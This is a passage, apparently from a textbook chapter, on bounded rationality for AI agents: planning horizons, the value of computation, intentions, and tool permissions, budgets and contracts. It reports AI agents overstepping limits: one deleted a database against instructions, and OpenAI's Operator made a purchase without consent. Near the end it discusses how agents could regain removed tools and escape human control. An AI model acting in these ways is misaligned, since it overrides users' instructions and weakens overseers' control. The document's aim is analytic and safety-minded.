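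A planner can also make up for a short search by estimating the value of the situation where the search ends, as chess programs do when they score a position without playing the game out. Suppose the one-step planner values a belief at the probability of the likelier fault, since that is its chance of success if it repairs next. A reading is then worth −0.05 + 0.80 = 0.75, so even this planner reads first. But the estimate must account for the time left. If the readings are "B" and then "A", the belief returns to 0.6 and 0.4, and another reading again looks better than a repair. The planner then spends its last step on that reading and never repairs the machine.

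*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested a planner with a learned estimate of this kind in a simulated driving-style control task, using horizons of 1, 5 and 9 steps. The five-step planner earned much more reward than the one-step planner and triggered its safety backup less often. The nine-step planner ended up no better than the five-step one. The estimate therefore made up for the limits of a five-step horizon, but not a one-step horizon.

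Many planners shorten the horizon gradually, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. They multiply a reward that is k steps away by γᵏ, so distant rewards count for less. The effective planning horizon is 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. On the broken machine, reading first is worth −0.05 + 0.80γ and repairing at once is worth 0.60, so the planner reads first only if γ is above about 0.81.

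The same thing happens in larger problems. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared a planner that maximises reward with one that also values information, like Levine's active predictor. In a diagnosis task and a bandit task, which both require several observations, the two planners behaved identically at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the success rate of the planner that valued information was higher by 7 percentage points in the diagnosis task and 22 in the bandit task. Valuing information made no difference when the horizon was shorter than the number of observations the agent needed.

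### When a shorter horizon is better

If an agent's world model is correct and planning uses no resources, planning over the full horizon is at least as good as planning over any shorter one. Both conditions usually fail, and with an inaccurate model, planning further ahead can lead to worse decisions even when it uses no resources.

Suppose the agent believes that the instrument that reads the broken machine is correct with probability 0.8, but the true probability is 0.5, so its readings are worthless. The two-step planner still takes a reading and follows it, which scores 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. The one-step planner still scores 0.60, because it never uses the false part of the model. The one-step planner does better whenever the true probability is below 0.65.

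*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) gives a general explanation. It distinguishes the discount factor used to judge the agent, γₑ, from the one the agent plans with, γ. The agent estimates the transition rule from data, finds the policy that would be best if the estimate were exact, and follows it in the real world. The planning loss is the difference in value between the truly best policy and the agent's policy, in the state where this difference is largest.

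Their explanation is that a longer horizon allows more policies to look best. For fixed states, actions and rewards, consider the set of policies that are optimal under at least one transition rule. At γ = 0 the set contains only one policy, as long as no two actions tie, because the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward wherever that action leads. As γ rises, the choice depends more on where the agent thinks its actions lead, and the set can only grow. Unless the highest reward is available in every state, the set eventually contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 policies.

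Statisticians know this problem as overfitting. A very flexible curve fitted to a few data points follows their random errors, and a planner that chooses among many policies on little data does much the same. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − p,

planning loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ) ÷ [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2R ÷ (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2|S||A||Π| ÷ p) ÷ 2n]

Here R is the largest possible reward, n is the number of times the agent has sampled each action in each state, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The left-hand term accounts for the loss from looking less far ahead, and is zero when γ equals γₑ. The loss from the inaccurate model is in the right-hand term, which grows with γ and shrinks as the agent collects data. The best γ is therefore usually at an intermediate value and rises with n.

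The formula gives the direction of these effects but not their size. If γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the left-hand term alone is 90R, while the most any policy can earn is 100R.

The experiments by Jiang and colleagues are better evidence. They generated 1,000 random worlds with ten states and two actions, and evaluated the agent using γₑ = 0.99. For each world they drew 1,000 data sets at each of several sizes, from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. The loss was lowest at an intermediate γ, and the best γ averaged well below 0.99 even with the largest data sets. In almost every world, the best γ rose with the amount of data.

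They found a similar pattern when the model was exact but too large to search completely. UCT plans by sampling possible futures from the current situation, so a small sample can misrepresent even an exact model. In RockSample, a standard POMDP test problem, UCT always earned the most reward at an intermediate search depth, and this depth increased as the number of sampled futures rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

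An agent can't calculate its own planning loss because it doesn't have the true model. Jiang and colleagues suggest using cross-validation to choose γ. The agent plans with part of its data and tests the policy on a model built from the rest. In their random worlds, this performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every sample size, even though such tests are biased when data are scarce.

Later work supports and refines the explanation. If the set of possible best policies grew in jumps as γ increased, γ would be a crude control. Jiang and colleagues had not ruled this out, but *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that the set appears to grow gradually. In *POMRL* (2022), the best horizon was longer when the agent had more samples or gave more weight to correct prior knowledge of the transition rule. A single horizon may also be wrong for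 an agent that knows some parts of its world better than others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) therefore sets the horizon separately for each state, according to how much error the model accumulates around it, and reports that agents learned good policies more efficiently this way.

A model's accuracy over one step may be a poor guide to how well an agent can plan with it. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned world model on a task called TwoRoom. The version that predicted the next step best was the worst for planning towards distant goals. One plausible explanation is that a more accurate model makes the planner commit to extreme actions whose bad effects appear only at the end of the planning horizon. But the versions also differed in how much of the past they used, which could also explain the result, and three versions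 of one model are too few to separate the two explanations.

### Short horizons and hidden states

Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, argue that short horizons are especially useful when the agent cannot see the whole state. In every finite MDP there is a discount factor above which the best policy no longer changes, so looking further ahead gains nothing. They computed this threshold for 10,000 random ten-state worlds, merging the states into fewer and fewer distinguishable observations. The threshold tended to fall as the number of observations fell. When all ten states looked the same, an agent that considered only immediate reward did as well as one that planned further ahead.

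They also trained 150 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with five discount factors and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, the agents with the longest horizon (the highest discount factor) received the most reward. With moderate noise, agents with some of the shorter horizons did better, and with heavy noise, no agent learned the task.

This seems to conflict with the broken machine example, where the fault is hidden and the one-step planner does worse than the two-step planner. But in the random worlds, no action could improve the agent's knowledge, because the agent used only its latest observation and always assigned equal probability to every state that could have produced it. An agent that remembers its readings and can take another has a reason to look further ahead.

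Even with a perfect model, the loss from planning over a short horizon varies from world to world. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify properties of the rewards and the transition rule that limit this loss. Lefebvre and Durand use one of these properties, the largest difference that a choice of action can make to the probabilities of the next state. It ranges from 0, where actions do not affect what happens next, to 2. A recommender system whose present suggestion has no effect on later ones is near 0 and can safely ignore the future. The broken machine is at 2, because with fault A one repair certainly fixes it and the other certainly wrecks it.

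### The value of a computation

So far the planner's depth has been fixed, and thinking has taken no time. In practice, an agent can usually choose between acting now and thinking longer. Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, mention MYCIN, an early program that advised doctors on infections. If a laboratory needed 48 hours to identify a specimen, MYCIN could not reach a decision before then, even though doctors often have to treat patients sooner, on partial evidence.

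Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed in 1991 that an agent should treat a computation as an action and choose it by its expected utility. At any moment the agent has a default action α, the best it has found so far. It can take α or carry out a computation S, after which it may prefer another action, α_S. The value of the computation is

V(S) = U(α_S) − U(α) − TC(|S|)

The first two terms give the gain from the changed choice, and TC(|S|) is the cost of delaying action while the computation runs. The agent repeatedly runs the computation with the highest expected value until no computation has a positive expected value, and then takes its default action.

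Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes. It knows that the coast road is worth 10, and it estimates the mountain road at 8. Checking the map for another minute would reveal the mountain road's actual value, which is 14 with probability 0.25 and 6 with probability 0.75, consistent with the estimate of 8. The robot would take the mountain road if it turned out to be worth 14 and the coast road otherwise, so it would get 0.25 × 14 + 0.75 × 10 = 11 on average, which is 1 more than it gets by leaving now. If a minute's delay reduces the payoff by 0.6, the robot should check the map, for an average net gain of 0.4, but if the delay reduces it by 1.2, checking loses 0.2 on average and the robot should leave at once.

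If the check could only reveal that the mountain road is worth 9 or 7, it would have no benefit, because the robot would take the coast road either way.

The formula subtracts the same cost of time whichever action the agent ends up taking, but this assumption fails when there is a hard deadline. Suppose the agent can work out the fault from the machine's error log, but then has no step left for a repair. Missing the deadline loses the agent 1.00 in utility if it would have made the right repair for certain, but only 0.60 if it would have repaired for fault A without knowing the fault. In such cases the agent has to compare the total utilities directly.

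### Deciding what to think about

To apply this rule, the agent must estimate the value of each computation before carrying it out. Estimating also takes time, so the agent should first decide whether the estimate is worth making. That decision requires another computation, which raises the same question again, and the regress has no natural end.

One could treat the agent's deliberation itself as a decision problem. Its states are the agent's beliefs, each computation is an action with a small penalty, and stopping yields the expected utility of the action that looks best at that point. The solution would specify what to compute and when to stop, and an agent that followed it would have what Russell calls metalevel rationality. But this problem is often harder than the original one, and solving it also takes time.

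Russell and Wefald's own solution is to estimate the value of computations crudely. Their agent considers one computation at a time and estimates its value as though it would have to act immediately afterwards. Both simplifications reduce the computation needed for the estimates, but they make the agent overlook computations that are useful only in combination.

For example, suppose the robot values the coast road at 10 and the mountain road at 8, and each check of the map raises or lowers the mountain road's estimate by 1.5 with equal probability. After one check the estimate is 9.5 or 6.5, so the robot would still take the coast road and the check appears worthless. After two checks the estimate reaches 11 with probability 0.25, which raises the robot's average result by 0.25. If each check subtracts 0.1 from the result and the robot makes a second check only when the first raises the estimate,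 the checks subtract 0.15 on average, leaving a net gain of 0.10. The one-step estimate misses this gain for the same reason that the one-step planner never takes a reading.

Another approach is to collect statistics in advance. Mark Boddy and Thomas Dean studied anytime algorithms, which can be interrupted at any moment and return a better answer the longer they run. One example is an algorithm that keeps improving a delivery route. A designer can run the algorithm many times to estimate its performance profile, the expected quality of the answer after each length of time. The agent can then look up how much another minute of computation is expected to improve the answer, instead of calculating it.

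Suppose the agent must respond to one event after four minutes and to another after six. Successive minutes of thought about the earlier event add 8, 4, 2 and 1 to the quality of the response, and those about the later event add 6, 5, 3 and 1. Boddy and Dean's procedure works backwards. It gives the last two minutes to the later event, since the earlier one is over by then, and they add 6 and 5. For the first four minutes, the largest remaining gains are 8, 4, 3 and 2, so the agent spends three minutes on the earlier event and one on the later, which brings the total gain to 28.

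Boddy and Dean proved that this procedure gives the best possible schedule if every extra minute on a problem adds no more value than the minute before. One-step estimates failed for the robot because its case did not meet this condition: the first check added nothing, but the next one could add something. The proof also assumes that the agent knows when the events will happen and that the response to one does not affect the value of the other.

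The designer can also decide in advance how far the program should act before it searches again. According to *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution*, most search programs that must act in real time use a fixed rule of this kind. RTA*, from 1990, always carries out a single action before it searches again, while the later LSS-LRTA* carries out the whole path to the edge of its search. A fixed rule ends the regress of deliberating about deliberation because the designer makes the decision beforehand, when time is less limited. The rule can still work badly in conditions the designer did not expect, so the paper explores letting the program decide during the search how far to commit itself.

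### Intentions

Carrying out several planned actions without searching again is a form of commitment. Michael Bratman argued that agents with limited resources need this kind of commitment, and so need intentions as well as beliefs and desires. Rao and Georgeff (2013) summarise his account in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, first published in 1991. An intention is a plan that the agent is committed to achieving. It saves deliberation by giving the agent a definite problem to work on, which is how to carry out the plan, and by ruling out options that conflict with the plan.

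The agent that had to put the Acme invoice through for payment illustrates both. Once it intends to submit the invoice, it has to work out how to get a draft approved. It need not consider deleting the invoice or reconsider whether the firm should pay, although its tools may allow either.

Rao and Georgeff give this account a formal version, which belongs to a family of designs called belief-desire-intention, or BDI, architectures. They represent a possible world as a tree with a single past and many futures, where the branches are the agent's own choices. What the agent cannot control or does not know, such as the result of an election, appears as a difference between trees. At each moment the agent has three sets of trees:

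- Belief worlds contain everything the agent thinks it could do, and each has a probability.
- Goal worlds keep only the branches that the agent considers worth pursuing, and each path has a payoff.
- Intention worlds keep only the branches that the agent has judged best and committed itself to.

In their example, Phil is a member of the US House of Representatives. He can stand for the House again, stand for the Senate or retire, and he can first pay for an opinion poll. All these options appear in his belief worlds, but retirement is missing from his goal worlds because he doesn't seriously consider it. If he stands for the House again, he is sure to keep his seat, which has a payoff of 200. Winning a Senate seat is worth 300 and losing the Senate race 100, so without further costs the Senate is the better choice if his probability of winning is above one half. Deliberation removes every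 branch except the best one for each result of the poll, and the remaining branches form his intention.

Each tree of intentions must be part of a tree of goals, and each tree of goals must be part of a tree of beliefs. An agent therefore cannot intend something it believes is impossible. Rao and Georgeff call their conditions very strong and relax them in other work.

The model describes commitment well but limited reasoning less well. Like the possible-worlds model of knowledge, it leads to a kind of logical omniscience, in which an agent intends every logical consequence of what it intends. Someone who intends to have a tooth out would also intend to have one tooth fewer. The trees also do not determine how long Phil should keep to his plan if the news changes.

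### How often to reconsider

An agent that never reconsiders its intentions may pursue a goal that has become impossible or pointless, while one that reconsiders after every step wastes time and loses most of the benefit of forming an intention. Ideally, an agent would deliberate exactly when deliberation would change its mind, but it generally cannot know when that is without deliberating.

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulated world to study such questions. A robot moves around a grid, picks up tiles and drops them into holes to score points, while tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear. The experimenter can set how quickly the world changes and how the robot reasons. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best way to control deliberation to depend largely on the environment.

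In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared two kinds of agent in a simplified Tileworld. Bold agents carry out their whole plan before they reconsider, and cautious agents reconsider at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents could do better when it changed quickly.

Suppose the next hole is always ten steps away and can vanish at any time. A bold robot walks all the way before checking whether the hole is still there. A cautious robot checks after every step and heads for another hole as soon as it finds the current one gone. Each check takes a tenth as long as a step. The following table gives the average number of holes each robot fills in the time it takes to walk 100 steps.

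| Chance that a hole vanishes during a step | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| 10 percent | 3.5 | 4.5 |

If looking takes as long as a step, the cautious robot fills only 4.5 holes in the slow world and 1.3 in the fast one, so the bold robot does better in both. The right level of commitment therefore depends on how long reconsidering takes as well as how fast the world changes.

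Here too, the designer can fix the rule in advance or let the agent estimate the value of reconsidering as it acts. The second option brings back the regress, but checking whether a hole still exists takes much less computation than planning a new route, so the agent can use such checks to decide when a full reconsideration is worthwhile.

### Current AI agents

A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers faces the same choice as the delivery robot. More reasoning takes time and money, and is worthwhile only if it improves the answer or the next tool call. A developer can set a fixed limit on the length of the reasoning in advance. If the model decides when to stop, its decision depends on patterns learned in training, which may suit some tasks better than others.

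The best-known measure of how much such agents can do is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR gave a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at no less than 16 hours.

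METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, so this figure is best read as a lower bound. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for many uses. If a model were equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, a 16-hour horizon at 50 percent success would correspond to about 5 hours at 80 percent.

A time horizon measures the length of a task, not the depth of the agent's search. A chess problem that takes an expert one minute may require looking eight moves ahead, while eight hours of data entry requires almost no looking ahead. An agent that replans after every tool call can finish a task with hundreds of steps while looking only one or two steps ahead, as long as it can notice and undo its mistakes.

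## Restricted tools: permissions, budgets and the value of a call

An agent can choose only among the actions available to it. For AI agents that work through software, many of these actions are calls to tools that other people provide and can limit, charge for or take away.

### What a tool is

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Tools Anyway?*, define a language model's tool as a program outside the model, which the model uses by writing a function call and its inputs. They distinguish three kinds:

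- Perception tools collect information about the world, such as the current time.
- Computation tools work something out, as a calculator or a translator does.
- Action tools change the world, for example by posting text on a website.

Each kind makes up for a weakness of language models that *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) lists: their knowledge is frozen, they make mistakes in simple operations such as addition, and they cannot act in the real world.

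A tool can be of more than one kind. A command in the database language SQL can calculate a square root, look up a name or add a row, and some commands do all three. It is therefore clearer to classify individual calls than whole tools.

*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) formally defines a tool as an oracle with a memory. For each command, the oracle returns an observation that depends on the command and the memory's current contents, and this observation is added to the model's text. A command can also change the memory, so the same command may return a different observation later.

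This fits into a POMDP if we count the tool's memory as part of the world's state and each call as an action. The three kinds of call then differ as follows:

| Kind of call | Effect on the state outside the agent | What the observation depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | None | The hidden state |
| Computation | None | Only the agent's input |
| Action | Changes it | Often only whether the call worked |

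Computation fits least well, because its result depends only on the agent's own input and so gives no information about the hidden state. An ideal agent already knows the result of every calculation, so the call is worth nothing to it. A limited agent may value the call highly because it makes feasible a policy that the agent could not follow on its own architecture. If the broken machine's error log takes the agent too long to work through, a code interpreter that does the calculation in one step lets it make the right repair in step 2, for a score of 1.00 minus the price of the call.

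### Four ways to restrict a tool

A designer who wants to limit a tool can change the formal problem in four ways:

1. She can delete the action from the set A, so that no policy includes it.
2. She can make the action available only in some states, so that the set of actions becomes A(s), as with the tool that could not submit the Acme invoice before approval.
3. She can set a budget of k calls. The number of calls left becomes part of the state, each call lowers it by one, and the tool is unavailable at zero.
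4. She can charge a price c, which leaves the set of actions alone and subtracts c from the utility for each call.

The broken machine already has a price of 0.05 for each reading and, with only three steps, an implicit budget of two.

Getting permission can also take time. If the agent has to use a step to ask for access to the instrument, it can take at most one reading, and its best score is 0.75 even if the answer is always yes. If the answer is yes with probability q, asking first gives 0.75q + 0.60(1 − q). This is never below 0.60, because the agent loses nothing by waiting.

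### What a reading is worth

The value of a call that provides information is the improvement it makes to the agent's decision, minus its price:

value of the call = Σₒ Pr(o) × max over a of EU(a | o) − max over a of EU(a) − c

Here a ranges over the two repairs and o over the possible observations. The formula has the same form as Russell and Wefald's value of a computation. For the first reading, it gives 0.80 − 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.15. The value of another reading depends on what the first one showed.

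After a reading of "A", the probability of fault A is 0.857. Another "A" would raise it to 0.96, and a "B" would lower it to 0.60. Fault A remains more probable in both cases, so a second reading cannot change the agent's decision to repair for A, and its value is −0.05.

After a first reading of "B", the probability of fault B is 0.727. A second "B" would raise it to 0.914, and the agent would repair for B. An "A" would return the agent to its starting probabilities, and it would repair for A instead. Averaged over both possible second readings, the agent succeeds with probability 0.80, so the second reading is worth 0.80 − 0.727 − 0.05 = 0.023. Since the first reading is "B" with probability 0.44, the option of a second one adds 0.01 to the score at the start.

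| Policy | Probability that the machine works | Average number of readings | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair for A at once | 0.600 | 0 | 0.600 |
| Take one reading and follow it | 0.800 | 1 | 0.750 |
| Always take two readings | 0.832 | 2 | 0.732 |
| Take a second reading only after "B" | 0.832 | 1.44 | 0.760 |

The agent that always takes two readings fixes the machine as often as the agent that stops after an "A", but it wastes 0.05 in 56 percent of cases.

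The two-step planner also reaches 0.760, since planning again after each observation leads it to take a second reading only after "B".

With a fourth step, the agent could take a third reading after a "B" and then an "A", which return its belief to where it started. This would raise its best score to 0.784. A budget of two readings would then lower this score by 0.024, whereas with three steps the same budget makes no difference.

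A tool's value also depends on the agent's other tools. Suppose the agent can also swap the machine for a working one, with 0.15 deducted from its score. Swapping at once scores 0.85, while the best plan that begins with a reading scores 0.816, so the agent no longer has a reason to use the instrument.

### A high price is not a ban

The best policy for the broken machine changes with the price of a reading:

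| Price of a reading | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.073 | Take a second reading only after "B" |
| 0.073 to 0.20 | Take one reading |
| Above 0.20 | Repair for A at once |

When a reading costs 0.21 and a working machine is worth 1, the agent behaves as if the workshop had removed the instrument. If a working machine is worth 10, a reading raises the expected result by 2.00, so the agent pays for it. If the workshop has actually removed the instrument, the agent has to repair without a reading, whatever a working machine is worth.

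An infinite penalty for a call would work like a ban, but expected utility theory does not allow infinite penalties. A wrecked machine would rank between a forbidden call and a working machine. A gamble between the call and the working machine would be infinitely bad if it had any chance of the call, so no such gamble could be exactly as good as the wrecked machine. This violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's Archimedean condition.

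Bans also make planning easier. An agent with limited resources may choose better from a short list of actions, although an ideal agent can never gain from having fewer. The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordances" for the actions that an environment makes possible for a particular agent. *What can I do here?* (2020) defines affordances for MDPs, so that an agent can plan faster by considering fewer actions. With 36 tools, as in some of Jeong and colleagues' database worlds, an agent has 46,656 possible sequences of three calls, even before it chooses the inputs. With five tools, it has 125. Heavily penalizing the use of the other 31 tools instead of banning them would not shorten the list, because the planner would still have to work out that none of them is worth using.

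A penalty on each call suits a tool that is sometimes worth using, but a ban is better when the designer cannot quantify the harm the tool might do or does not trust the agent to weigh it.

### When reasoning is enough

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose instead that an agent should make an external call if and only if reasoning alone cannot resolve the remaining uncertainty. They treat both reasoning steps and external calls as tools for reducing uncertainty. Reasoning rearranges information the agent already has, while external calls bring in new information or change the world.

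In one example, two agents have to say whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers. One looks up each composer, and the other answers from what it already knows. Both answers are correct, but by this test the lookups were unjustified.

The theory defines a model's knowledge boundary as the border between tasks the model can reliably complete by reasoning alone and tasks that require outside help. The agent cannot observe this boundary, so it estimates the probability p that it will succeed without an external call. If p is at least some threshold α, it keeps reasoning. Otherwise, it makes a call.

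The boundary differs between models, so no single policy for using tools suits them all. This part of the theory is convincing. It also fits Wang, Cheng and colleagues' observation that tools had added little in translation and summarising, where the tool would usually be another language model with few advantages over the one calling it.

We can apply the threshold rule to the broken machine. The agent's task here is to name the fault rather than repair it, because a repair changes the world and so counts as an external call. The agent's probability of naming the fault correctly without another reading is 0.60 at the start, 0.857 after an "A" and 0.727 after a "B".

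| Threshold α | What the agent does | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.60 | Repairs for A at once | 0.600 |
| 0.60 to 0.727 | Takes one reading | 0.750 |
| 0.727 to 0.857 | Takes a second reading only after "B" | 0.760 |
| Above 0.857 | Always takes two readings | 0.732 |

The best threshold α depends on what a reading costs. If a reading costs 0.10 instead of 0.05, taking one reading is best, and α should lie between 0.60 and 0.727. Wang, Qian and colleagues say explicitly that their rule is not based on cost or delay, but a designer cannot choose a good α without knowing what a call costs.

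The rule also doesn't account for whether a call could improve the decision. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent takes another reading after an "A". This reading reduces the agent's uncertainty on average, but the agent will make the same repair whatever the result.

The rule conflicts most sharply with the agent's score when a call would lower the score less than the reasoning it replaces. Suppose the agent can work out the fault from the error log correctly and in time, but the computation lowers its score by 0.12. A code interpreter gives the same answer and lowers the score by only 0.01. The agent would score 0.88 by reasoning and 0.99 by calling the interpreter, but the rule forbids the call because reasoning is enough.

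Wang, Qian and colleagues argue that tools only move a task's difficulty elsewhere and never remove it. They define the task's required effort as the smallest total of internal and external effort with which any policy can complete it. By this definition, no successful policy can use less than the required effort, but some may use more. They also say that effort, as they define it, does not measure the resources used, so their argument cannot show that reasoning takes no more resources than calling a tool.

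Their argument about learning is better. An agent that hands over tasks it could do itself gets no practice at them and does not improve. This is a good reason to restrict calls during training, but a weaker one when the model's parameters are fixed afterwards. Even in training, one can weigh the benefit of practice against its cost. In the error-log example, practice would have to reduce the cost of reasoning from 0.12 to below 0.01 before it saved anything. Wang, Qian and colleagues accept that their position best suits settings where improving the agent's abilities matters more than speed or control.

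### Being able and being allowed

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes an AI system's affordances, the ways it can affect the world, from its permissions, its authorisations to use them. It describes an AI system that exceeded its permissions by deleting an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code. OpenAI's Operator agent also exceeded its permissions when a user asked it only to find the cheapest option and it bought that option without asking. OpenAI had trained Operator to get consent before such purchases.

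A permission that exists only as an instruction leaves the forbidden action in the set A. The instruction is a condition on the goal, which the agent may misunderstand or ignore. If a separate program blocks the call, the action is no longer in A(s). *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) recommends such enforcement for important limits. Proving that an agent will never generate a harmful plan may be intractable, but checking a small program that inspects each action before it happens is much easier.

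Foster also thinks agents should need stronger justification for actions they cannot undo. Such a rule can lower an agent's score. Suppose the workshop forbids any repair unless the agent is at least 90 percent sure of the fault. The agent then takes two readings and repairs only if they agree. It fixes 64 percent of the machines and scores 0.64 − 0.10 = 0.54, less than it would score by repairing for A at once.

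However, the restricted policy wrecks only 4 percent of the machines, compared with 16.8 percent under the best unrestricted policy. The utility function gives wrecked and broken machines the same score of 0. If a wrecked machine is really worse than a broken one by more than about 1.7, the workshop does better with the rule. A permission can therefore make up for something the designer left out of the utility function.

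### Limits as a contract

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, begin with a team whose AI agents got into a loop of asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days before anyone noticed, and the bill was $47,000. To prevent such cases, they propose giving every agent a contract with seven parts:

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

- I and O specify the inputs the agent receives and the outputs it must deliver.
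- S lists the tools and other skills it may use.
- R sets its budgets, such as 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), 10 web searches and $5.
- T sets the starting time and the maximum duration.
- Φ is a list of weighted success criteria, whose total must reach a threshold.
- Ψ lists the events that end the contract, such as running out of any one resource.

S restricts the set of actions, R and T add counters and a clock to the state, and Φ is a satisficing goal in Simon's sense. The contract puts no value on resources, so an agent gets no credit for leaving half its budget unused unless somebody adds a criterion for this. The definitions also contain a slip, since they allow an agent to use its whole budget but count the contract as violated once it has done so. Taken literally, the violation rule would let an agent with a budget of two readings take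 only one.

An agent can delegate work by writing contracts for other agents. For each resource, the total that all the agents use must not exceed the original budget B:

Σⱼ cⱼ ≤ B

This conservation law limits the total but not how it is divided. Suppose two agents each have a broken machine and share a budget of two readings. With one reading each, they score 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.50. If one agent gets both readings, they score 0.76 + 0.60 = 1.36. Ye and Tan suggest setting aside a reserve of 10 to 15 percent and dividing the rest equally, by estimated difficulty or by negotiation. Any budget an agent doesn't use returns to a shared pool. Foster would apply a similar principle to permissions, so that an agent can pass on only a subset of its own.

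Ye and Tan tested contracts in four experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite models. In one, an agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another agent tested it. With a contract, the pair had 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and could see how much they had used. Without a contract, they had six rounds and no token limit. The contract reduced average use by 90 percent, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and made the variance in use 525 times smaller.

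The share of problems solved fell from 60.0 to 52.9 percent. The drop is not statistically significant, but a test with 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of that size. It is also unclear which part of the contract saved the tokens. On average, the pair with a contract used only 7 percent of its token budget and 1.71 of its three rounds, so telling the agents about the limits may have mattered more than enforcing them.

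In another experiment, three agents researched 50 topics with a joint budget of 100,000 tokens. There were no violations of the conservation law, but one agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it. The number of tokens in a call is known only after the call ends, so a contract can prevent the next call but cannot interrupt one that is already running.

The third experiment compared three settings on 50 logic puzzles:

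| Reasoning effort | Time limit | Average time | Timed out | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 seconds | 6.9 seconds | 26% | 70% |
| Low | 10 seconds | 12.5 seconds | 14% | 76% |
| Medium | 30 seconds | 16.9 seconds | 10% | 86% |

Runs with more resources had better results, but the time limits may explain much of the difference, since a quarter of the runs in the fastest setting timed out. The low-effort runs took longer on average than their time limit, so this limit was not strict either. In the last experiment, on 24 crisis-communication tasks, contracts reduced token use by 23 percent without a significant loss of quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it.

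### Tools that lead to more tools

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes three components of agency, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the extent of an agent's possible actions, goal-directedness is its capacity to prefer some outcomes to others, and intelligence is its knowledge and its ability to reason with that knowledge. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, may be very intelligent and want many things but, on this account, has no affordances.

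They claim that an AI system needs all three components to escape human control in the ways they fear, and that removing any one would prevent most such cases. This would help designers, who can list a system's tools much more easily than they can inspect its goals.

The main objection is that an agent may use the affordances it has to gain new ones. Suppose the workshop removes the instrument for testing the machine but lets the agent send messages. At each step, the agent can ask a technician with the same kind of instrument to take a reading. If nothing is deducted from its score for asking, the agent scores 0.832, more than the 0.760 it scored with its own instrument. Removing a tool therefore works only if the agent cannot use its remaining actions to get the tool back or achieve the same result.

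Agents can also combine tools. *Understanding Tool Discovery and Tool Innovation Using Active Inference* (2023) describes a simulated agent that learned to use one tool to reach sideways and another to reach up or down. When a reward required both, the agent made a new compound tool. The example is very simple, and the researchers helped by representing horizontal and vertical reach separately in the agent's model. Still, a designer who approved the two tools separately would not have considered the compound tool.

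Bengio and colleagues recognise much of this objection. They point out that a system confined to an isolated computer can still affect the world through its operators, and that skills such as persuasion and programming let it take more actions. A more intelligent system can do more with the same tools, so the components are less separable than the claim about removing any one of them suggests.

Their own proposal, a system called Scientist AI, restricts two components. It is meant to have no goals, and its only actions are to answer questions with probabilities. Even these answers can affect the world, because people act on them. An election forecast, for instance, may influence the result. If several forecasts would each come true once published, the system in effect chooses among them. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if it did not exist or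 had no influence.

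## Standards of rationality for a limited agent

An agent that scores 0.60 on the broken machine may have chosen badly, or it may have done the best its computer allows. Comparing it with an ideal agent does not settle which is true, because the ideal agent would score higher either way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, it is uncontroversial that real agents have limited senses, memory and processing speed, but controversial how far these limits should shape a theory of rationality. Researchers who think the limits should shape it have proposed several standards, which differ mainly in what has to be chosen well.

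### Policies, deliberations and programs

Russell and Subramanian compare four standards:

| Standard | What has to be best | What the standard ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | The policy, out of all policies | Whether any program can produce it |
| Calculative rationality | The answer, whenever it comes | How long the answer takes |
| Metalevel rationality | The deliberation and action, for each decision | The time it takes to choose a deliberation |
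| Bounded optimality | The program, out of all those the machine can run | The time it takes to find the program |

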